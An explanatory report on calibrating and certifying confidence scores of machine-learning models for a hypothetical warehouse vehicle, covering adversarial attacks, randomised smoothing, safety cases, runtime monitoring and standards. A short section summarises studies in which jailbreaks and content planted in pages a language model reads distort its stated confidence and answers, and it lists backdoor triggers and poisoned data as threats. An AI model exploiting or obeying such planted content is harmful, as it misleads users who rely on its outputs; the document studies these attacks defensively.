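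In this audit, the owner runs the model on reference data and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the reported result is correct without revealing anything else about the model. The auditor learns whether the calibration error in every bin is below an agreed limit. The audit takes less than a second per case for the loan and income models, but about 333 seconds per image for a network that estimates age from faces, so 1,000 images would take almost four days.

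The audit works only if the reference data include enough cases from the targeted group. A failed audit does not prove dishonesty, because ordinary miscalibration produces the same result, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

### Language models

Attackers can also manipulate the confidence that a language model states in words. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and small changes to ordinary prompts. Both could seriously distort the stated confidence, but they could also change the answers.

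*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) ran a stricter test, keeping the answer exactly the same, on models that answer questions about images. It measured confidence with several methods, some using the model's internals and others working from outside. For short answers, no method remained both informative and reliable against an attacker with access to the check. For long answers, two of four models still performed better than chance. The attack requires full access to the model and a separate calculation for each item. Changes designed for one model did not work on another.

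An attacker with less access can plant misleading content in the pages a model reads. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) found that one kind of planted content reduced a model's accuracy in choosing actions from 94.8% to 36.8%, while its mean confidence was still 83.4%. This attack changed the answers, so checking accuracy on labelled examples would reveal it. A confidence threshold would be much less useful, because several of the models tested were often wrong even at high confidence.

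The problem extends beyond images and text. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) proposes label-preserving attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items.

### Defences without a guarantee

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that it gives no significant protection against their attack, although in their results it helped against small changes. With white-box changes of up to 0.0005, the average accepted error rate was 14.5% for an adversarially trained EfficientNet and 29.2% for the ordinary one. With changes of up to 0.005, adversarial training no longer helped.

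Obadinma and colleagues compared a wider range of defences against the attack that lowers right outputs and raises wrong ones. These are some of the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
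| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Obadinma and colleagues designed the last two defences themselves. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) calls theirs the only known study to propose a defence against attacks on uncertainty.

Compression scaling has the lowest ECE in the table, but it would be dangerous in the vehicle. It is based on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and confident, so it moves low scores into a narrow range of high ones. This corrects the scores of the many right outputs whose confidence the attack lowered, but it also raises the scores of wrong outputs, which could push more false clears above a fixed threshold.

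### Certified bounds

All these defences could fail against an untried attack. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can have a certain effect. The usual way to get one for a large network is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and combines the results.

The standard certificate, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), consists of an output and a radius. No change to the input smaller than the radius can alter the smoothed model's output. Because the method estimates probabilities from a sample of noisy copies of the input, the certificate has a small chance, chosen in advance, of being wrong.

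This certificate covers only the answer, so an attacker could still change the confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to calculate a radius within which the smoothed model's confidence stays above a chosen value. With two classes, keeping the confidence in "person" above 0.01 also keeps the confidence in "clear" below 0.99, as the vehicle requires.

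Suppose the average confidence in "clear" over the noisy copies is p. If nothing else is known about the scores, a change of size r can raise this average to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With p = 0.90 and σ = 0.25, the bound reaches 0.99 when r is 0.26, so no smaller change can make the vehicle accept this output.

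A radius of 0.26 is very small for a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by only 0.0007 is enough to reach a size of 0.26. Changing each by 0.005, as in the attacks described above, gives a size of 1.9. A printed pattern on clothing would far exceed the radius, because turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.7. Kumar, Levine and Feizi obtain significantly larger radii by also using the distribution of scores over the noisy copies, but the certificate still covers only changes up to its radius.

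Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies of one image, far too many for a vehicle to process as it approaches a crossing. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) points out that large radii also require training the model to cope with the noise. The guarantees apply to values added to the pixels, according to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), so they don't automatically cover a rotated camera or a replaced image. In the 2026 experiments on vision-language models, smoothing seemed to work until the attacker took it into account.

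Certified calibration extends the idea from one image to a test set. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts with certified lower and upper bounds on the confidence of each output. In the worst case, the confidence of every correct output falls to its lower bound and the confidence of every wrong output rises to its upper bound. The certified Brier score is the Brier score in this worst case.

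For example, suppose 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.95, and 950 of them are right. Their Brier score is 0.0475. If changes within the radius can move each score anywhere between 0.90 and 0.98, the certified Brier score is

0.95 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.05 × 0.98² = 0.0575

No attack within the radius can produce a higher Brier score on these 1,000 images. The result is an average and does not cover other images. For the vehicle, engineers could use the same bounds to count the occupied test crossings where "clear" could reach 0.99. That count would be the most false clears an attacker could cause on the test set within the radius.

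### An attack as a scenario

The vehicle's 0.2% error rate on accepted outputs is an average over crossings as they normally occur, but an attacker doesn't choose crossings at random. If 3 of 1,500 accepted outputs are wrong, an attacker who can find or create the conditions behind those 3 can produce a false clear whenever they want. More labelled crossings would make the average more precise without showing how easily an attacker could do this.

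The engineers also cannot use the camera's test results to estimate how often attacks will happen, because that depends on who has access to the vehicle and a reason to interfere with it. They therefore enter an attack in the hazard analysis as a scenario, with a stated attacker, route and effect. Qi and colleagues do this in their analysis of the underwater vehicle, where they enter "attack" as a deviation and list altered inputs, hidden triggers in the model and poisoned training data as separate threats, each with its own countermeasure. For poisoned data, they suggest a detector that checks where the data came from.

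In the warehouse, the team could assume that an intruder on the network can produce a false clear at any crossing they choose. On test data, the camera model misses a person 18% of the time and the scanner fails on 1% of demands, so the vehicle reaches about 1 in 560 occupied crossings at full speed. When the intruder produces a false clear, the camera gives no protection and the rate rises to 1 in 100. If the intruder can also reach the scanner through the same network, the rate is higher still. The team would then have a reason to put the scanner on a separate circuit and to restrict who can change the calibration data.

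## How is the assumption written into a safety case and checked in operation?

For ordinary crossings, without an attacker, the hazard analysis relies on an assumption about the camera model. Engineers cannot test it if the safety case states only that "the model is calibrated". That statement does not specify which outputs it covers, in what conditions, or how large an error would refute it. It also demands more than the vehicle needs, which is a low error rate among the outputs it acts on. A testable version could read:

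> When version 3.2 of the camera model outputs "clear" with a confidence of at least 0.99, at most 0.52% of those outputs are wrong (upper bound at 95% confidence). The bound comes from a sample of 1,500 such outputs from this site, 3 of which were wrong. It applies to the marked crossings in this warehouse, in the lighting and work clothing that the test images cover, while a person is present at no more than 1% of crossings. The assumption lapses if conditions leave that range, if an audit finds at least 3 errors among 200 accepted outputs, or if anyone changes the model, the camera, the threshold or the rule for who counts as being at a crossing.

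The 0.52% bound was calculated earlier from counted errors, so it does not depend on calibration. The limit on how often people are present is easy to overlook, but it matters because the accepted error rate rises with the number of people, even if the model, lighting and clothing stay the same.

### The argument around the claim

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides templates for such an argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team fills in a template with claims, their context and the evidence for them. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, the whole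 process results in 34 pieces of evidence.

Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as their example. They use figures such as the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and the number it will pass to derive a requirement that the detector find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Fewer than 1% of frames may contain false detections, and positions must be correct to within 1.2 metres. They translate these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. The detector must reach this score across stated levels of rain, fog and glare.

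These requirements are testable, but none of them concerns calibration. Mean average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so multiplying all the logits of a two-class model by 1.5 would change the scores but not the mean average precision. A team that copied the example would therefore need to add a calibration requirement for the vehicle's threshold of 0.99.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that people should actively challenge a safety argument. A short version for the vehicle could therefore include the evidence against the claim:

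| Part | Entry for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.52% of accepted "clear" outputs are wrong |
| Context | The model version, threshold and operating domain stated above |
| Evidence | 3 errors in 1,500 labelled outputs, from crossings that developers did not use to train the model or choose the threshold |
| Counter-evidence | Confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar images, labellers may have overlooked people, and the sample may lack rare conditions |

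Abrecht and colleagues provide a checklist of fourteen safety concerns for finding counter-evidence, grouped under the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation. They warn that a network's confidence can be poorly calibrated, especially on data unlike its training data, and that its uncertainty estimates can fail on new data just as its other outputs can. A second uncertainty score from the same camera model would therefore only weakly support the first.

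Counting the model's errors deals with poor calibration on the test data, but not with unfamiliar images. Two of the other concerns could make the count too low. If nearly identical images from one approach appear in both the training and test data, the model will seem more reliable than it is. And if the labellers missed 2 false clears, the sample really contained 5, and the bound should be 0.70% instead of 0.52%.

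### Checks without labels

The original AMLAS guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), requires teams to record key assumptions, monitor them throughout operation and reduce the risk if one fails. In its example, a car has a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The guide's template has separate claims for detecting dangerous errors and for responding to them. The warehouse vehicle could respond by slowing down at every crossing until engineers have measured the error rate again.

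An input monitor compares new camera images with the training images. Ferreira and colleagues report that simple image statistics work well for detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather, but not subtler changes such as unfamiliar clothing. A more sensitive method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the training images, then treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unfamiliar image. But this network may learn different features from the camera model, so it may miss changes that affect that model.

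Other monitors examine the camera model's internal values. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layers or methods to use. They note that several monitors with good results in their original papers performed poorly in a later comparison. They also stress that an image's familiarity is not a reliable sign of whether it is safe.

A monitor of the score distribution needs only the vehicle's own records. In 12 hours, the vehicle passes 240 crossings and normally accepts about 216. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the vehicle accepts fewer than 204. If nothing has changed, this happens in less than 1% of 12-hour periods. If people are present at 10% of crossings, the vehicle accepts about 200 on average, and the alarm sounds in about 70% of periods. However, as the earlier comparison of label shift and covariate shift showed, acceptances can fall this much with hardly any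 change in false clears. An alarm therefore justifies labeling some crossings but doesn't measure the error rate.

Accuracy estimates made without labels are too imprecise for this claim. Even on natural variants of ImageNet, where Garg and colleagues' method did well, its average error was 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.52% that the engineers need to check.

| Check | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
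|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Covariate shift, such as failing lamps | Concept shift; label shift, if images with people are still rare; grey clothing |
| Score monitor | Label shift; a new camera that raises or lowers scores | Concept shift; any loss of accuracy that leaves scores unchanged |
| Accuracy estimate without labels | Shifts that fit the method's assumption | Concept shift and any other shift that violates the assumption |
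| Audit with labels | Any shift that raises the error rate enough | Small increases; brief or rare conditions; concept shift, if labellers apply the old rule |

### An audit with labels

Suppose someone labels every accepted crossing, and the engineers count the false clears in each batch of 200. They raise an alarm if there are at least 3. If errors are independent, the probability of an alarm is

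P(at least 3 errors) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2)

At the original error rate of 0.2%, these three probabilities are about 0.670, 0.269 and 0.054, which leaves a 0.8% chance of a false alarm. The table compares this rule with an alarm at 2 errors:

| Accepted error rate | Expected errors in 200 | Alarm at 2 errors | Alarm at 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, unchanged | 0.4 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 0.67%, workers in grey clothing | 1.3 | 39% | 15% |
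| 2.2%, people at 10% of crossings | 4.4 | 94% | 82% |

In a year of 4,000 operating hours, the vehicle would complete about 360 audits. An alarm threshold of 3 errors per audit would produce about 3 false alarms a year, and a threshold of 2 would produce about 22.

With the alarm set at 3, an audit detects the rise to 2.2% about 80% of the time. At the busier site, the vehicle accepts about 17 crossings an hour, so the audit takes 12 hours, during which about four false clears occur. The scanner has to stop the vehicle each time, and at its normal failure rate it has a 4% chance of failing at least once. If the staff had time to label only one accepted crossing in five, the audit would take 60 hours and about 22 false clears would occur.

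Engineers could shorten the delay by labelling each day's crossings immediately and raising the alarm at the third error. At the higher error rate, the third error would occur after about 8 hours on average.

Grey clothing is much harder to detect, although it more than triples the number of false clears. Each audit has a 15% chance of raising an alarm, so detection takes about seven audits on average. By then the vehicle has driven for 74 hours and produced about nine false clears.

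An audit that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the claim still holds. Even if an audit of 200 accepted outputs finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1.5%, nearly three times the 0.52% in the safety case. Engineers can combine several audits to get a tighter bound if conditions stayed the same throughout.

The vehicle can also get some labels from its second sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that check a camera model's output against laser measurements or a second camera. If the warehouse scanner triggers an emergency stop after an accepted "clear" output, that output was probably wrong. On test data this should happen about once every 28 hours, and at the busier site about once every 3 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking warning signs like these as safety performance indicators, which measure whether a supporting claim in the safety case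 still holds. Their example is a self-driving car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians.

Counting scanner stops could reveal a rise in false clears about as quickly as the audit, without anyone labelling images. But the scanner may also stop for a pallet, and the count leaves out anyone both sensors miss. The engineers would still need to label some crossings to find such cases. After a real alarm, they also need new labels to recalibrate the model or choose a new threshold.

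### Confidence tied to operating conditions

A system could adjust its confidence as soon as conditions change, instead of waiting for an audit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a way to do this for automated valet parking. In its example, a driver leaves the car at a drop-off area, and the car parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

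One method starts with a hazard analysis and a fault tree, which identify conditions such as fog, rain or poor light that could make the object detector fail. It then turns the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. The network also includes the detector's own uncertainty, measured with dropout, and how well the training data cover the relevant situations. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current weather, road type and speed, and the network updates the probability that the detector is safe to rely on.

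Here is how this could work in the warehouse. Suppose experts estimate that 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong when workers wear familiar clothing and 2% when they don't. If there is a 10% chance that the clothing is unfamiliar, the network calculates an error rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

When a manager reports that new uniforms have arrived, the estimate immediately rises to 2%. But if the experts' estimate for unfamiliar clothing should have been 10%, the correct first result was 1.09%. The calculation is only as reliable as the tables, which experts initially supply in the valet-parking method.

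Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, by changing the weather while the car drove. They showed that the software could calculate a confidence value during the simulation, but they did not report how often the detector was right at each value. The result is therefore a proof of concept and does not show that the values are calibrated.

They also used decision trees to learn the limits of safe operation from simulated drives. The published limits need review because one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h under certain lighting, fog and sun conditions, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same conditions if rainfall is below a limit.

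### Understanding and independent checks

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that statistics alone cannot justify very low failure rates. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Testing a claim of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about 115,000 years.

For conventional systems, engineers can reduce this burden with the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier, because they understand the design. If they are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction for another 10n hours. This argument doesn't apply to the camera model, which is known to produce a false clear about every 28 hours. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby consider neural networks too opaque for such confidence.

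They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and adding a simpler, conventionally engineered guard that can override it. For example, a drone can use a learned controller while a separate navigation system keeps it inside a permitted area. The safety argument then depends mainly on the guard, which engineers can analyse in detail.

The warehouse scanner could be such a guard. If the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1.4 metres to stop. The scanner has to detect any object within that distance, plus a margin, but it doesn't need to recognise people.

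A better scanner would also make the camera's error rate much less important. The vehicle encounters a person 0.2 times an hour, so with a scanner that failed on only 1 demand in 10,000, the residual hazard rate would be at most 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 an hour, even if the camera missed everyone. This is less than a tenth of the original 0.00036. Engineers would still have to justify the scanner's failure rate in the warehouse's dust and glare, but they could combine tests with an analysis of its design.

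This approach requires something definite to check. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can fully specify the conditions a car will encounter, or the intended behaviour of a network that interprets them. Engineers can define "an object within 1.4 metres", but they cannot write a complete rule for which pixels show a pedestrian. A guard that recognises pedestrians may therefore need machine learning too.

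Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system has no independent knowledge of the world against which to check its perception, and that a simple emergency brake may react too abruptly or too often. As a compromise, they propose adding a second, different perception system so that the simple brake acts less often. They claim only weak assurance for this layer because testing cannot establish that the two perception systems fail independently.

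Their case for a simple guard is therefore strongest for slow vehicles in controlled spaces. The warehouse vehicle can stop for every object without much disruption. On a public road, as Ferreira and colleagues note, a car that stopped for everything a laser detects would be impractical, so its emergency system has to distinguish pedestrians from other vehicles. Engineers then also have to measure how often the system gets that distinction wrong.

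## What do standards and regulators require of confidence scores?

The warehouse safety case relies on error counts instead of the model's confidence. Published standards and advice to regulators differ on whether engineers may read a confidence score as a probability. Some call for calibrating the score first, while an adviser to Britain's nuclear regulator warns against reading it as a probability at all.

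### The documents and their status

A company must follow a standard only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Even then, only the standard's normative parts contain requirements, while its informative parts give guidance and examples.

The general text on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually cite as TR 5469. It was published in January 2024 as a technical report, and the certification company Nemko explains that such reports offer guidance without mandatory requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

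ISO and IEC are preparing a further document, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, summarizes the scope of Part 1, which covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. The summary does not mention confidence or calibration. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

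For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) sets requirements for conformity and explains how the existing ISO 26262 series on functional safety applies to AI systems. TR 5469 refers engineers to another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for ways to choose test scenarios. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products more broadly, requires developers to support every claim in the safety case with evidence and reasoning, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This requirement applies to claims in general and does not specifically require calibration.

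DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually cited as DIN SPEC 92005, is the document most directly about confidence. It covers uncertainty quantification, the methods for estimating how uncertain a model's output is. A consortium wrote it, and DIN lists the March 2024 edition as current. According to DIN's scope statement, it contains guidance and requirements. A company can adopt these voluntarily or accept them in a contract.

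The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (final version, 4 March 2026) from Adelard, a safety consultancy. The report advises on how regulation could develop and does not impose duties on nuclear operators.

A report by the National Academies, a scientific advisory body in the United States, sets out gaps and research needs. It is not binding either.

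The table compares the four documents that address confidence or uncertainty directly:

| Document | Calibration | Named measure | Evidence under shift | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Needed to turn confidence into a probability | None in the passage on confidence | Varied test data, but no separate test of calibration | Field data and incident statistics |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Has its own clause | Common metrics in an informative annex | Includes detection of unfamiliar data among the applications | Includes runtime monitoring among the applications |
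| Adelard | Advises against reading the score as a probability | None for confidence | Analysis showing that test data match operation | Checks on inputs and outputs, with the safety argument kept up to date |
| National Academies | Needed for every learned component | A definition, but no metric | Calibration data close to operation, and tests in each scenario | Detection of novelties and adjustment to changing data |

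None of these four documents determines what the law requires, so a manufacturer must separately check the binding rules for its product. In the European Union, these include the AI Act, whose Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Aircraft and medical devices have their own regulators.

### Confidence as a probability

TR 5469 treats confidence as useful but says it "requires careful calibration to a probability". It warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong outputs with high confidence. This can happen when an input is outside the range of the training data or when a familiar input is changed slightly, as in an adversarial attack. Calibrating the scores on ordinary test images would therefore not remove every risk that TR 5469 lists.

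Adelard goes further. It considers scores that a model learns to produce, scores based on the strength of the output signal, and scores based on how stable the output is for similar inputs. It regards all three as approximations that engineers should not interpret as probabilities or use as the basis for reliability calculations. This rules out using the warehouse vehicle's mean confidence in a fault tree.

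Adelard also advises against relying on confidence values during operation, because there is little evidence of how they correspond to the probability of a correct output. This reason is too broad for familiar data, where engineers can collect that evidence, as Guo and colleagues did. It is much stronger for new conditions.

Ignoring the score could also make the vehicle more dangerous. If it kept its speed at every "clear" output, false clears in the earlier attack example would rise from 1.8 to 4 per 1,000 crossings. The vehicle could avoid this by slowing at every crossing, but then the camera model would no longer affect its speed.

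The National Academies want a system to respond to uncertainty. For example, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can see the object better. The Academies conclude that learned components need calibrated uncertainty to support such decisions. Their definition of calibration also covers outputs other than classes. If a model gives a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading, with a probability of 0.99, the set must contain the true destination 99% of the time.

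The two reports' positions on the vehicle are closer than their wording suggests. A vehicle can slow down when confidence is low even if the score is not a probability, and engineers can measure the remaining error rate. Adelard's warning applies most strongly when a high score is the reason to keep going or to remove another safeguard.

### Measures and sample sizes

DIN SPEC 92005 has separate clauses on calibration and overconfidence. An annex lists common calibration metrics, recalibration methods and reliability diagrams for classes and for continuous quantities such as positions. DIN marks this annex as informative, so it does not make the listed metrics compulsory.

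The annex on use cases includes a drone that combines sensor readings to find its landing pad, and a traffic-sign recogniser with an uncertainty wrapper. In Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the deputy chairman of the group that wrote the document recommends it as a major step forward, though he acknowledges that he is probably biased.

According to TR 5469, a single metric discards information and can hide safety problems, so engineers should use several, including ones for dangerous misclassifications. How much engineers trust each metric should depend on the number of test cases and a stated confidence level, such as 95%.

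For a function that detects people, TR 5469 describes tests on a large dataset. The target failure rate and the confidence interval determine the dataset's size. The earlier figure of 1,500 error-free outputs for the vehicle is based on the same reasoning, which does not require a calibrated score.

According to the National Academies, calibration needs comparatively little data. That is plausible for fitting a temperature, but confirming a low accepted error rate afterwards requires the much larger samples calculated earlier.

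### Evidence for changed conditions

TR 5469 links the test data to the hazard analysis through four criteria. Applied to the vehicle, they could look like this:

| Criterion | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| The data include every scenario that the hazard analysis identified as relevant to safety | People are present at crossings in some test images |
| The data cover reasonable variations of each dangerous situation | Some people wear grey, crouch behind trolleys or stand in dim light |
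| Each situation has enough data, with enough variety | The images show many workers on many days |
| Results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together | Moving a person slightly does not change the output to "clear" |

Engineers should also consider shifts caused by time, weather and location when deciding how much data to collect. All four criteria concern the model's results in general, and none specifically covers whether its confidence stays calibrated. A team could meet them by measuring accuracy alone and still not know how many errors have confidence above the vehicle's threshold. The team would find out by applying the criteria to accepted outputs.

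According to Adelard, a good result on held-out data is not enough, because developers often split one dataset into training and test portions, and both can lack the same conditions. If nobody wore grey when the warehouse images were collected, testing would not reveal a problem with grey clothing. Adelard calls for further analysis to show that the data are equivalent to what the system will meet in operation.

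It also states that a description of the operating environment must include how often different inputs occur, as well as their limits. This supports the condition in the vehicle's safety case that people are present at no more than 1% of crossings.

The National Academies recommend dividing operation into scenarios and having a separate team measure error rates and calibration in each. Suppose the warehouse has two kinds of lighting and three kinds of work clothing, which makes six combinations. Supporting an error rate of 0.2% in each combination would take 6 × 1,500 = 9,000 accepted outputs without an error. At 18 accepted crossings an hour, that is 500 hours of driving if all six are equally common, and longer if some are rare.

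Even this would not cover conditions that nobody included in the scenarios. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have a detector for novel inputs, but they acknowledge that engineers cannot check before deployment whether their examples of novel inputs represent those that will appear. Calibration has a similar weakness, because it depends on an assumed distribution of operating data. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events.

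The methods for judging such components are also unsettled. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) describes how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question. Adelard recommends research into how far structured methods such as HAZOP (IEC 61882) apply to systems with AI. It also calls for a collection of typical AI faults and guidewords for finding them.

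### Monitoring and model updates

Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor. An environment monitor checks whether inputs are within the permitted range, a health monitor examines the model's internal state, and a behaviour monitor limits what the system can do. For the vehicle, these could be a light sensor, the confidence score and a speed limiter.

The confidence score is the least independent of the three because it comes from the same model as the output it is supposed to check. Adelard warns that such a monitor shares many of the model's problems. TR 5469 allows monitors that use AI, but recommends that engineers consider how independent those monitors are from the main system.

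These monitors act while the vehicle is driving, but they do not show whether its error rate has changed over several months. To track such changes, TR 5469 suggests recording field data and using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety. It also advises engineers to consider intervening if the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. Its passages on monitoring set no audit interval or alarm limit, so the warehouse team would have to justify its own rule of raising an alarm at 3 or more errors in 200 accepted outputs.

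The National Academies want systems in changing environments to detect new kinds of objects, collect data on them and retrain the model. They also suggest adjusting calibration during operation as the data change. However, each update can make the evidence gathered for the previous version less applicable. Adelard expects any change to the training data, model or training process to require complete revalidation, because nobody can reliably predict how the change will affect the model's behavior on other inputs.

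The vehicle needs about 83 hours to collect another 1,500 accepted crossings. If it drives 4,000 hours a year and developers update the model every month, this would take up a quarter of the driving time between updates. Engineers could save time by running each new version on stored images, but Adelard warns that repeatedly changing a model in response to test results can make it fit the test cases too closely. Testing on stored images also can't measure how the new version handles a uniform introduced after they were taken.
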